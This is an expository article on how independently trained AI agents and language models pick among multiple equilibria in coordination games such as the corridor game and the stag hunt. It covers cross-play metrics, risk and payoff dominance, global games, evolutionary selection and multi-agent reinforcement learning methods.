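# How independently trained AI agents select among multiple equilibria

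## Several stable outcomes and partners who never trained together

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what the others choose. Many of these situations have more than one stable outcome, and equilibrium selection is the question of which one the players reach. The question now matters in practice for artificial intelligence because separate companies build agents that have to deal with each other on roads and in shared software projects. Two of these agents can fail together even if each is good at its job.

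Two delivery robots that meet head-on in a corridor can pass if both swerve to their own left or both swerve to their own right, but they collide if one goes left and the other right. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses almost this example. Robots that learn by practising with copies of themselves settle on left or right at random, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time when they meet. Poor training isn't the cause, because each robot passes its own practice partner every time.

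A small table holds the whole problem. The first number in each cell is robot A's payoff and the second is robot B's.

| | B swerves left | B swerves right |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A swerves right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan of action. In the corridor it is a single choice, but in a longer game it has to cover every situation the player might face. Researchers who train agents usually call a strategy a policy.

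A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In symbols, $u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$ for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $s_i$, where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $s_i^*$ is that player's equilibrium strategy and $s_{-i}^*$ are the other players' equilibrium strategies. Left-left and right-right are both equilibria, since a robot that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Left-right is not an equilibrium, because either robot would gain by switching.

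In a third equilibrium, each robot tosses a private coin to choose a side. If B goes left half the time, A expects ½ from either side and gains nothing by changing, so the arrangement is stable in Nash's sense, but it is a poor outcome. The average payoff equals that of the separately trained robots, but the pattern of failures differs. Robots that toss coins may crash at one meeting and pass at the next, whereas two robots with fixed habits either always pass or always crash, and their payoff averages ½ only across many pairs.

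### What the players want

A stable outcome is not always a good one. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. In the corridor, left-left and right-right are Pareto-optimal, but coin-tossing is not. The robots have identical payoffs and do equally well passing on either side, so they lose only if their choices fail to match.

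Now suppose the floor is rough on one side, so that passing on the left takes longer.

| | B swerves left | B swerves right |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A swerves right | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here both robots rank the unequal equilibria the same way, preferring right-right to left-left. Left-left is no longer Pareto-optimal, but it is still a Nash equilibrium because a robot that moves to the right alone gets 0 instead of 1. Two robots can therefore stay in the worse outcome indefinitely, each responding correctly to the other. This group includes the stag hunt, in which the better equilibrium is also riskier to pursue.

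The players can also rank the outcomes in opposite orders. Suppose passing on the left leaves robot A close to its next stop but sends robot B the long way round, while passing on the right does the reverse.

| | B swerves left | B swerves right |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves left | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A swerves right | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each robot does better by giving in than by crashing, so both ways of passing are equilibria. Because both are also Pareto-optimal, Pareto-optimality cannot decide between them. A game like this is a bargaining problem.

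When the two sides rank the equilibria in opposite order, it matters whom the robots work for. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, here the two delivery firms. The payoffs in the table are the firms' gains, and treating them as the robots' own payoffs assumes that training made each robot pursue what its firm wants. The principal need not be the developer. If both firms rent robots from a manufacturer whose training happens to favour the left, B's firm gets the worse outcome because of a habit that nobody at the firm chose. When the equilibria are equivalent, a mismatch hurts both principals equally, and neither has a reason to care how the robots avoid it.

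Two robots can coordinate by watching the same public coin toss and swerving left on heads and right on tails. If a robot expects its partner to follow the coin, ignoring the coin gets it 0, so neither gains by deviating. With the payoffs above, each firm's expected payoff is 2.5. This is a correlated equilibrium, a stable arrangement in which players condition their choices on a shared signal, as drivers do with traffic lights. (Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, one in which the signal adds nothing.) The coin works only if both robots see the same toss and interpret heads the same way. If one manufacturer wires heads to left and another wires it to right, their robots will crash at every meeting, so manufacturers still have to coordinate on what the signal means.

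Repeating a game creates many more equilibria. According to the folk theorem, if the same players keep meeting and care enough about later rounds, almost any achievable set of average payoffs can occur in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the worst payoff the others could force on it.

### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play means training or testing an agent with its training partners or copies of itself. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure, in which one learner controls both players, improves both strategies over many rounds, and keeps the result for later use. If the process converges, it reaches a Nash equilibrium. The method has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker.

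Those successes come from two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss and it does not matter which equilibrium the learner finds. To see why, let $(a, b)$ and $(a', b')$ both be equilibria, and let $u$ be what the first player wins. Since $a$ is a best reply to $b$, $u(a,b) \ge u(a',b)$. Since $b'$ minimizes what the first player wins with $a'$, $u(a',b) \ge u(a',b')$. The same two steps with the pairs exchanged give $u(a',b') \ge u(a,b') \ge u(a,b)$. All four values are therefore equal, so a player loses nothing by playing its part of one equilibrium while the opponent plays its part of another. Treutlein and colleagues give this interchangeability as the reason the odd habits of self-play agents do no harm in zero-sum games, at least against optimal opponents.

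In the corridor, "an equilibrium strategy" is not enough, because half of left-left joined to half of right-right is a collision.

Cross-play measures that risk. It means testing together agents that come from separate training runs or separate developers. Many games have distinct roles, such as a player who gives hints and a player who acts on them, and two agents may do well one way round and badly the other. The usual score for agents $A$ and $B$ therefore averages over both assignments:

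$$XP(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,J(A_1, B_2) + J(B_1, A_2)\,\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $A_1$ is agent $A$ in the first role and $B_2$ is agent $B$ in the second. If $A$ as hint-giver with $B$ earns 10 and the reverse earns 0, the score is 5. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) arrange these scores in a grid that pairs every agent with itself and every other agent. The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. The difference between the two averages shows how much the agents depend on habits specific to their own training run.

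The formula suits games with a common reward. When principals rank the outcomes differently, each has its own payoff, and a single average would hide who did better. An average can mislead even with a common reward. Wolski and colleagues observed that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several separate values, much as the corridor robots score either 1 or 0 and never ½, so a few training runs may miss some of the clusters.

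A high self-play score is a poor guide to how well an agent will play with an unfamiliar partner, because self-play rewards any habit that both partners share, however arbitrary. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, players see everyone's cards except their own. Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents by one method, varying the network design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with each other. A different self-play agent in the same work had almost the same score with its own partner, 23.99, but scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed.

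### What "independently trained" covers

Researchers use "independently trained" for several degrees of separation. In the closest case, two agents come from the same program and differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the program's random draws and therefore the network's starting weights and early moves. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the standard set-up for zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with a separately trained partner at first meeting. In this set-up, the designers may agree on a learning rule but not on seeds. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes cross-play within one training method from cross-play between methods, and tests both.

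Suppose a fraction $p$ of one developer's training runs produce robots that swerve left, and a fraction $q$ of another's do. A robot from the first developer successfully passes a robot from the second with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, which is 50% when $p = q = 0.5$. If the first developer's training leans left, with $p = 0.9$, robots from two of its runs pass each other 82% of the time. If the second developer's training leans right to the same degree, with $q = 0.1$, its own robots also pass each other 82% of the time, but robots from different developers do so only 18% of the time. Tests between seeds therefore measure how consistent one training process is, but not whether another developer's process leans the other way.

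Wolski and colleagues tried to measure how much a change of code shifts agents' tendency toward one equilibrium over another. They wrote 22 variants of one training program, changing details such as the learning-rate schedule and how the network's weights are initialized, and trained each with eight seeds. All the variants used Other-Play, a learning rule designed for play with unfamiliar partners. The team dropped half of the variants because they played too poorly even in self-play. Among the other eleven, in a cooperative game built as an alternative to Hanabi, the average cross-play score was 4.89 within a variant and 4.85 between variants, a difference well inside the margin of error.

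This result is somewhat reassuring about the less demanding test. But one team produced all the variants, so the variants share that team's reading of the algorithm, and the result covers one learning rule in one game. Details can matter elsewhere. Wolski and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Forkel and colleagues that, under a standard training algorithm, the strength of the reward for behaving randomly makes a real difference to cross-play.

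Agents from separate developers may have even less in common, with no shared code or learning rule and only some of the same training data. Differences in data alone could produce the lopsided case in the arithmetic, since a driving system trained on British roads and one trained on French roads would strongly favour opposite sides. Shared data could also help agents coordinate, since companies that build language models use much of the same public text and their models might pick up the same habits from it.

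So far the habits do not seem to be shared widely enough. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave five language models from different developers, all released in late 2025, nine small cooperative problems and asked each model to write a program that could play every role. They treated each program as the counterpart of one training run. The programs did clearly worse with other programs than with copies of themselves, whether the same model or different models had written them. The instructions had explained this cross-play test and told the models to aim for a high score on it.

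Evidence from outside the laboratory is thin. In 2020, Hu and colleagues gave cars from several manufacturers, meeting daily in unfamiliar traffic, as an example of the problem. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026), an October post on a blog about driverless cars, includes a pedestrian's video of a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab facing off in the street. Herger suggests that the companies trained their vehicles to cope with erratic human drivers, but that they now also meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. That may be right, but the video cannot show whether the cars were following conflicting conventions or were each cautiously waiting for the others to move. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2024 video of two Waymo cars failing to coordinate with each other, so sharing a manufacturer does not rule out such trouble.

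## Payoff dominance and risk dominance in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, the better equilibrium is not the safer one to aim for. It was in the corridor with the rough floor, where both robots preferred to pass on the right and a robot with no idea what the other would do also did best to go right. In the stag hunt, two hunters each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hunt a stag or hares. Catching the stag takes both of them. Either can catch hares alone, and catches more if the other hunts the stag.

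| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Stag-stag and hare-hare are both Nash equilibria. Stag-stag is payoff-dominant because it gives each hunter more than hare-hare does. But a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, while a hare hunter gets at least 2 whatever the other does. In 1988 the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, in which they tried to identify the one equilibrium that rational players should reach in any game. They had considerable difficulty with conflicts of this kind. Van Damme (2002) works through their theory with these same payoffs in *Strategic Equilibrium*.

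### How sure a hunter has to be

Suppose hunter A thinks B will hunt stag with probability $p$. Hunting stag then gives A an expected payoff of $4p$, and hunting hare gives $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$. Stag is better only if $4p > 2 + p$, which means $p > 2/3$, so A should still hunt hare if B is 60% likely to hunt stag.

The threshold depends on how much a hunter loses by deviating alone from each equilibrium. Switching to hare at stag-stag lowers the hunter's payoff from 4 to 3, a loss of $d_S = 1$, while switching to stag at hare-hare lowers it from 2 to 0, a loss of $d_H = 2$. The threshold is $d_H/(d_S + d_H) = 2/3$.

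Harsanyi and Selten's test for risk dominance multiplies the two hunters' losses from deviating alone at each equilibrium. The product is $1 \times 1 = 1$ at stag-stag and $2 \times 2 = 4$ at hare-hare, so hare-hare is risk-dominant. When both players face the same payoffs, the test is equivalent to comparing a hunter's average payoff from each action if the other hunter is equally likely to choose either. Stag averages 2 and hare averages 2.5.

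Harsanyi and Selten justified multiplying the losses by showing that, in games with two players and two strategies each, only this ranking meets four conditions. It must rank one equilibrium above the other or rank them equally. It must rank them equally if the game is symmetric and the players prefer opposite equilibria. Making an equilibrium more attractive to one player must never lower its rank. The ranking must depend only on best replies, meaning which choice is best for each belief about the other player.

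Payoff dominance violates the condition about best replies. If each hunter is taxed 3 whenever the other hunts stag, stag-stag gives each hunter 1, hare-hare still gives each 2, and both get 0 if their choices differ. Neither hunter can avoid the tax by changing their own choice, so the threshold is still 2/3 and hare-hare is still risk-dominant. But hare-hare is now payoff-dominant too. Before the tax, stag-stag was payoff-dominant because each hunter benefited so much from the *other's* choice. That benefit counts as a reason to hunt stag under payoff dominance but not under risk dominance.

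### The tracing procedure

For games with more players or strategies, Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance through a model of reasoning called the tracing procedure. In this model, the players know that one of two equilibria is the solution but not which one, and they adjust their expectations step by step until these stop changing.

Each hunter first supposes that the other already knows the solution. If A thinks the solution is stag-stag with probability $z$, A will hunt stag when $z$ is above 2/3. B can follow this reasoning but does not know A's $z$, so B treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A third of those values lie above 2/3, so B expects A to hunt stag with probability 1/3. By the same reasoning, A expects B to hunt stag with probability 1/3.

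The hunters then make provisional plans. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability 1/3, stag pays 4/3 and hare pays 7/3, so both plan to hunt hare. But now the plans don't fit the expectations behind them, since each hunter allowed for some chance of stag and the other is planning on hare for certain. To close the gap, Harsanyi and Selten let a weight $t$ rise gradually from 0 to 1. At each value of $t$, player $i$ maximizes

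$$t\,u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) + (1-t)\,u_i(s_i, p_{-i})$$

where $s_{-i}$ is the other player's current plan and $p_{-i}$ is the starting expectation about that player. At $t = 0$ only the starting expectation counts, and at $t = 1$ the players are back in the original game. In the stag hunt, hare leads stag by 1 at the start and by 2 at the end. Neither hunter ever changes plan, and the procedure ends at hare-hare.

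Suppose instead that A expects B to hunt stag with probability 0.8, while B expects A to hunt stag with probability only 0.5. At first, A plans to hunt stag and B plans to hunt hare. As $t$ rises, A gives more weight to B's actual plan, and at $t = 1/6$ A switches to hare. B would have switched to stag at $t = 1/3$, but A has already switched to hare by then, so this case also ends at hare-hare. Van Damme maps which pairs of starting expectations lead to which equilibrium, and a sixth of the map's area leads to stag-stag.

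If both hunters would switch at the same moment, the path splits and the procedure gives no single answer. To fix this, Harsanyi and Selten add a small logarithmic term to the payoffs, which gives every strategy at least a small probability. In larger games risk dominance can also be circular, so that one equilibrium dominates a second, the second dominates a third, and the third dominates the first. If several equilibria remain after the comparisons, they run the tracing procedure from an even mixture of them, replace them with the equilibrium it reaches, and compare again.

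### Can the hunters talk their way to the stag?

Harsanyi and Selten chose stag-stag because their theory ranks payoff dominance first and uses risk dominance only if payoff dominance does not settle the choice. They reasoned that rational players can rely on each other to act rationally as a group, and that a group would never pick an equilibrium that is worse for every player.

They also wanted the solution to depend only on a game's mathematical structure. This excludes shared history and focal points, which are options that stand out for reasons beyond the payoffs. In the plain corridor game, where left and right have identical payoffs, players who follow the theory can do no better than toss coins. In the stag hunt, the payoffs do distinguish the equilibria, so it mattered a great deal which comparison came first.

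Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) argues that two hunters can't solve the problem by promising each other to hunt stag, even though stag-stag is an equilibrium and neither would gain by breaking the agreement if the other kept it. Suppose B secretly means to hunt hare. B gets 3 if A hunts stag and only 2 if A hunts hare, so B wants A to hunt stag. B would also want this if B really meant to hunt stag. B will therefore promise stag in either case, and A learns nothing from the promise. If A thought B was equally likely to hunt stag or hare before the conversation, A should still think so after it.

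Harsanyi and Selten discussed the argument in the postscript to their book. They conceded that free communication might not bring about payoff dominance, and concluded that anyone who considers payoff dominance essential to rationality has to build it into the definition of rationality from the start. Van Damme finds their case for doing so unconvincing, and Harsanyi eventually did too. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) measured the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, used these incentives to estimate how likely each equilibrium was to come about, and selected the most likely one as the solution. He no longer gave payoff dominance priority, and in the stag hunt he now selected the risk-dominant equilibrium.

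Other theorists doubted that talk is so useless. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, recount two replies. Farrell (1988) found Aumann's argument compelling if a hunter decides what to do before deciding what to say, but thought the matter much less clear if the hunter speaks first. A hunter who has just promised to hunt stag, and thinks the other may have believed it, has a reason to keep the promise. Farrell and Rabin (1996) accepted that the argument had force but still suspected that talk would do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on stag.

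A tax of 1, instead of 3, on a hunter whose partner goes after the stag would make the dispute testable. Stag-stag then pays 3 each, hare pays 2 whatever the other hunter does, and the threshold is still 2/3. A hunter who plans on hare therefore no longer has anything to gain from a false promise. If Aumann is right, talk should work much better in this version than in the original.

### Experiments with people

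Clark and colleagues ran this comparison at the University of Manchester with 160 volunteers, in eight sessions of 20. In half of the sessions, the lower-paying choice gave a fixed, safe amount. In the others, it paid a little more if the opponent took the risky choice, as hare does in the original stag hunt. Participants saw the choices only as colours, with no mention of hunting. Each played ten rounds for money, with a new opponent every time. In half of each kind of session, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose", knowing that their answer was not binding.

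| | Both take the risky choice | Both take the safer choice | Choices differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed safe payoff, no messages | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Fixed safe payoff, messages | 70% | 16.5% | 13.5% |
| Payoff depends on opponent, no messages | 5.5% | 67.5% | 27% |
| Payoff depends on opponent, messages | 18.5% | 34.5% | 47% |

Without messages, players in both games mostly settled on the risk-dominant equilibrium. With messages, they made much the same promises in both games. The share who announced the risky choice rose from 66% in the first round to 88% by the fourth and stayed there. But after both players had announced the risky choice, more than 96% of choices matched the announcement in the game with a fixed safe payoff, compared with fewer than half in the other game.

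These results largely support Aumann's argument, but not entirely. Messages more than tripled the rate of success even where, by his argument, promises should carry no information. They also raised the share of mismatches from 27% to 47%, so many people trusted a promise and got the worst payoff in the game. The 20 people in each session kept playing each other and so influenced one another, which means the eight sessions provide less independent evidence than 160 participants might suggest. It is reassuring that the team ran every condition in 1994 and again in 1996 with very similar results.

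The game with a fixed safe payoff came from earlier work by Cooper and colleagues. According to Clark and colleagues, Cooper's team found in 1990 that people mostly reached the risk-dominant equilibrium without messages and the payoff-dominant one when both players could send messages. Messages from only one player helped much less. Also in 1990, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found that people missed the better equilibrium in a more complex game where aiming for it was risky.

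Risk dominance does not fully describe how people choose. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports on a game in which one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet only half of the participants made the choice that leads to it.

### Small errors about the payoffs

The players in Manchester might have settled on the safer choice because they were cautious. But *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) showed that a slight error in observing the payoffs can be enough to make hunters choose hare, even if they care only about their expected payoff. The paper calls this set-up a global game because the players face a whole range of possible games and have to plan for all of them.

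Suppose the value of hares varies. A hunter who chooses hare gets $x$ if the other also chooses hare and $x + 1$ if the other chooses stag. A hunter who chooses stag still gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. The original game has $x = 2$. Both hunters know that all values of $x$ between −1 and 4 are equally likely, and each privately observes $x$ with a tiny error.

If $x$ is below 0, stag is better whatever the other hunter does, and if $x$ is above 3, hare is. Both equilibria exist only between these values. A hunter who observes a value just under 3 knows that the other's observation is equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is about an even chance that the other has seen a value above 3 and will certainly hunt hare. Stag then yields at most 2 and hare about 3 or more, so this hunter also hunts hare. A hunter who observes a slightly lower value can reason the same way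 about *that* hunter, and so on for successively lower values.

The same thing happens from the bottom, where the certainty of stag spreads upward from 0. The two processes meet at the value where a hunter who gives the other even odds is indifferent:

$$4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = x + \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad x = \tfrac{3}{2}$$

Both hunt stag when $x$ is below 1.5 and hare when it is above. The risk-dominant equilibrium switches from stag to hare at the same point, because the threshold belief in this family of games is $x/3$, which passes one half at 1.5. At $x = 2$ both hunt hare, even though both may be practically certain that stag-stag is better. Each knows the payoffs almost exactly, but neither can be sure what the other believes about their beliefs, and so on for higher orders of belief.

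With two players and two strategies, the result does not depend on how the errors are distributed. Ady Pauzner and co-authors extended it to games with more players and actions in which each player's incentive to choose a higher action grows as others do so. They found that a single outcome still survives as the errors shrink, but which one survives may depend on details of the errors' distribution.

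With more than two players, the global game and the tracing procedure can also select different equilibria. Suppose $n$ hunters get 1 each if all of them hunt stag, a stag hunter gets nothing otherwise, and hare always pays $x$. According to van Damme, the tracing procedure leads to stag if $(1-x)^{n-1} > x$, while the global game, with its slight uncertainty about payoffs, leads to stag only if $1/n > x$. For two hunters, both conditions reduce to $x < 1/2$. For three hunters and $x = 0.35$, the tracing procedure leads to stag and the global game leads to hare.

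### Rare mistakes in a population

Risk dominance also emerges among people who hardly reason at all. Suppose 100 hunters meet repeatedly, and each plays the best reply to what the others did last time. If more than two-thirds hunted stag, everyone hunts stag from the next round on, and if fewer did, everyone hunts hare from then on. Which equilibrium they reach therefore depends only on where they started, and the set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium is called its basin of attraction. Because the threshold belief is 2/3, the basin of hare-hare covers about two-thirds of the possible starting points, and the basin of stag-stag covers the remaining third.

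Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, added rare random mistakes to a process of this kind, and H. Peyton Young published a closely related analysis the same year. Suppose each hunter makes a mistake with a small probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. About 34 of the 100 hunters have to err in the same round to move the population from stag to hare, and about 67 to move it back. The chances of these shifts are roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{34}$ and $\varepsilon^{67}$, so as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the shift back to stag becomes ever rarer relative to the shift to hare, and the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare. Theorists call an equilibrium stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

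The long-run prediction is correct, but it may take so long to come true that it never becomes relevant. With an error rate of 1%, a population of 100 stag hunters would need more than $10^{39}$ rounds, on average, before enough of them made an error in the same round. Ellison (1993) concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines play in a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

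Ellison also found that the waiting time does not become enormous as the population grows if the hunters are arranged in a circle and each interacts only with the two next to them. Two adjacent hare hunters are then enough for hare hunting to spread to everyone. A stag hunter beside them has one neighbour who hunts hare, so the chance of meeting a stag hunter is only 50%, which is below the threshold for hunting stag. That hunter switches to hare, then the next one does, and so on around the circle.

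Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, showed that a mixed population can move quickly too, if mistakes are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. The waiting time grows exponentially with the number of players when noise is below a critical level, but stays bounded for any number of players when noise is above it. For an initial error rate of about 5%, they estimated a typical wait of 20 to 50 periods, with each person reconsidering once per period on average. This answers much of the complaint about speed, but the outcome then depends on how often people actually make mistakes.

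The outcome also depends on when players err. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, considered a stag hunt that pays 8 each for stag-stag and 6 each for hare-hare, while a lone stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter opposite gets 4. Hare-hare is risk-dominant, with a threshold of 3/5. They set the error rate to $\varepsilon$ when the population is in the basin of hare-hare and $\varepsilon^a$ when it is in the basin of stag-stag. In a large population, any $a$ above 3/2 reverses the prediction, and the population spends nearly all its time at stag-stag. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, stag hunters must err less than about once in 1,000 rounds for this to happen. By the same reasoning, the game with payoffs of 4 and 2 needs an $a$ above 2, or less than one error in 10,000 rounds.

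Bergin and Lipman proved the much more general result that suitable small error rates can produce any long-run outcome that the process without mistakes allows. The error rates have to shrink at different speeds, because a fixed ratio between them, such as one group being ten times as careful as the other, makes no difference in the limit.

Whether stag hunters make fewer mistakes than hare hunters depends on what counts as a mistake. If mistakes are experiments, Bergin and Lipman's pattern makes sense, because hunters who already get the highest payoff in the game have little reason to try anything else. Kreindler and Young instead assume that mistakes are slips, which people make less often when they would lose more. A hunter loses 1 by leaving stag-stag and 2 by leaving hare-hare, so slips are more common among stag hunters, which strengthens the case for hare.

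People in all of these populations play best replies, but those who follow other rules can reach a different equilibrium. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys models in which people copy whoever is doing best. In a population of hare hunters, two people who happen to hunt stag together earn 4, more than anyone else, so the rest copy them. Robson and Vega-Redondo showed that a population with random meetings reaches the payoff-dominant equilibrium in this way. People who can choose where to live may also reach it, by moving away from neighbours who hunt hare. If some people cannot move, both equilibria can persist, with those people still hunting hare.

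## How trained agents play the stag hunt

A reinforcement learner acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever paid well. In the stag hunt, what pays well depends on the partner, so the learner ends up following the partners it trains with. Suppose it hunts stag with probability $x$ and its partner does so with probability $p$. With the original stag hunt payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the learner's expected payoff is

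$$V(x) = 4px + (2+p)(1-x), \qquad \frac{dV}{dx} = 3p - 2$$

Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, change the policy in whichever direction raises $V$. They raise $x$ if $p$ is above 2/3 and lower it if $p$ is below. The direction does not depend on $x$, so an agent that hunts stag nine times out of ten will learn to stop if its partner hunts stag only six times out of ten.

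### Starting policies, partners and rewards

In self-play the partner is a copy of the learner, so $p = x$. If $x$ starts above 2/3, it climbs until both copies always hunt stag. If it starts lower, each update reduces $x$, which makes hunting stag less rewarding, so $x$ keeps falling. With starting values spread evenly between 0 and 1, about a third of training runs reach stag. Two separate learners reach it less often. If they learn at the same speed, they reach stag only when their starting probabilities add up to more than 4/3, which holds for 2/9 (22%) of possible pairs.

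Assuming that starting values are spread evenly overstates how often agents would end at stag. A new neural network usually chooses between two actions about equally often, so its starting value is near 1/2. That is below the threshold, so nearly every run would end at hare. If a designer first trained the network to imitate players who hunt stag 80% of the time, nearly every run would end at stag, even with the same algorithm and payoffs.

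The mix of partners an agent meets during training matters just as much. Suppose half of the partners always hunt stag and the other half are copies of the learner. The learner then needs $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x > \tfrac23$ to move toward stag, so every run that starts above 1/3 ends there. If starting points are evenly spread, that is two-thirds of runs. If the fixed half always hunts hare instead, the learner meets stag hunters at most half the time, and every run ends at hare. Training with diverse partners, a common remedy for arbitrary habits, can therefore guarantee the worse equilibrium in the stag hunt if the mix contains too many hare hunters.

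Designers can also change the reward. If a learner receives its own payoff plus $w$ times its partner's, the threshold becomes

$$p^* = \frac{2-w}{3+3w}$$

This is 2/3 for a selfish learner, 1/3 at $w = \tfrac12$, and 1/6 for a learner that counts both payoffs equally. In *Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018) found that making a single agent prosocial, so that it cares about its partner's reward, can raise the chance that both reach the good outcome, including in games that the agents learned from raw pixels. In the small game with two separate learners, one fully prosocial agent raises the share of starting pairs that reach stag from 22% to about 71%, and two raise it to 94%.

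The developer of the prosocial agent can gain from this even if it cares only about its own principal, because the selfish partner is still learning and starts to hunt stag too. Against a partner that has stopped learning and hunts stag 30% of the time, the prosocial agent still hunts stag. This benefits the partner's principal, but the agent's own principal earns 1.2 per game, compared with 2.3 if the agent hunted hare.

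Reward randomization does not change what the finished agent values. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang et al., 2021) trained agents in versions of a game with randomly altered rewards, then evaluated and fine-tuned the resulting policies in the original game. If one altered version pays a lone stag hunter 3 instead of 0, hunting stag is better whatever the partner does, so agents learn it in every run. When the original payoffs return, both agents are already hunting stag, and neither gains by switching to hare.

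In *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Christianos and colleagues (2022) changed the learner's assumption about its partners. Each learner evaluates an action as if the others will respond with whatever is best for that learner. It therefore values stag at 4 and hare at 3, and hunts stag. The method is meant for games in which the same outcome is best for every learner, where this optimism is reasonable if all the learners share it. A partner trained another way may not respond as the learner assumes.

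### Robustness pulls toward hare

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that an algorithm that computes Nash equilibria from estimated payoffs can jump from one equilibrium to another when the estimates change slightly. Two developers with almost identical estimates could therefore end up with incompatible agents. The paper instead proposes an equilibrium between players who choose somewhat noisily and dislike risk. With enough noise and risk aversion, this equilibrium is unique and changes smoothly with the payoffs.

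In the stag hunt, it is easy to see which way this leans. Take the noise alone, using the logit rule, under which better actions are more likely but no action is certain. A symmetric equilibrium has to satisfy

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\epsilon(3p-2)}}$$

where a larger $\epsilon$ means more precise choices. At $\epsilon = 1$ there is only one solution, with both hunters choosing stag about 20% of the time. At $\epsilon = 5$ a solution near 99% stag exists as well, and the selection problem is back. So noise does settle the question at $\epsilon = 1$, but it settles it near hare.

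Risk aversion works in the same direction. One measure that Gonzales and colleagues use gives extra weight to bad outcomes through a parameter $\tau$. A hunter who must pick stag or hare outright then prefers stag only if

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > (1+e^{-\tau})\,e^{3\tau}$$

The threshold is the usual 2/3 when $\tau$ is near 0, about 0.88 at $\tau = 0.5$, and above 0.96 at $\tau = 1$.

In experiments on coordination benchmarks, Gonzales and colleagues found that their method performed competitively in self-play and was substantially more robust in cross-play than methods based on Nash equilibrium. In a stag hunt, whether it is worth giving up some payoff for robustness depends on how unreliable strangers are. If a partner departs from its usual choice one time in five, an agent's average payoff falls from 4 to 3.2 at stag-stag and rises from 2 to 2.2 at hare-hare. The agent at hare-hare earns more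 than the one at stag-stag only when partners depart from their usual choice more than 40% of the time.

### Language models without messages

In experiments with language models, researchers rarely train the models on the game. They describe the payoffs in a prompt, and the model's choices reflect its training on text and the developer's later training.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other and copies of themselves, with five trials per pairing in each game. Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only against fixed strategies, with one trial each. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew the length and saw the full history. Affonso gave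 the options neutral letters and shuffled their order so that a word such as "cooperate" could not sway the choice.

Two of the games are stag hunts. The standard one has the payoffs used above and a threshold of 2/3. In the riskier one, each player gets 5 if both hunt stag and 3 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. These payoffs raise the threshold to 3/4.

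Affonso reports how often players' choices matched, not how often they hunted stag. The matching rate, pooled over six coordination games, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across models. Two hare hunters match just as two stag hunters do, so a high rate is compatible with either equilibrium. The pool also includes matching pennies, in which one player wins by *not* matching and perfect play gives a matching rate of one half. The models' similar matching rates therefore don't show whether they would aim for the same equilibrium.

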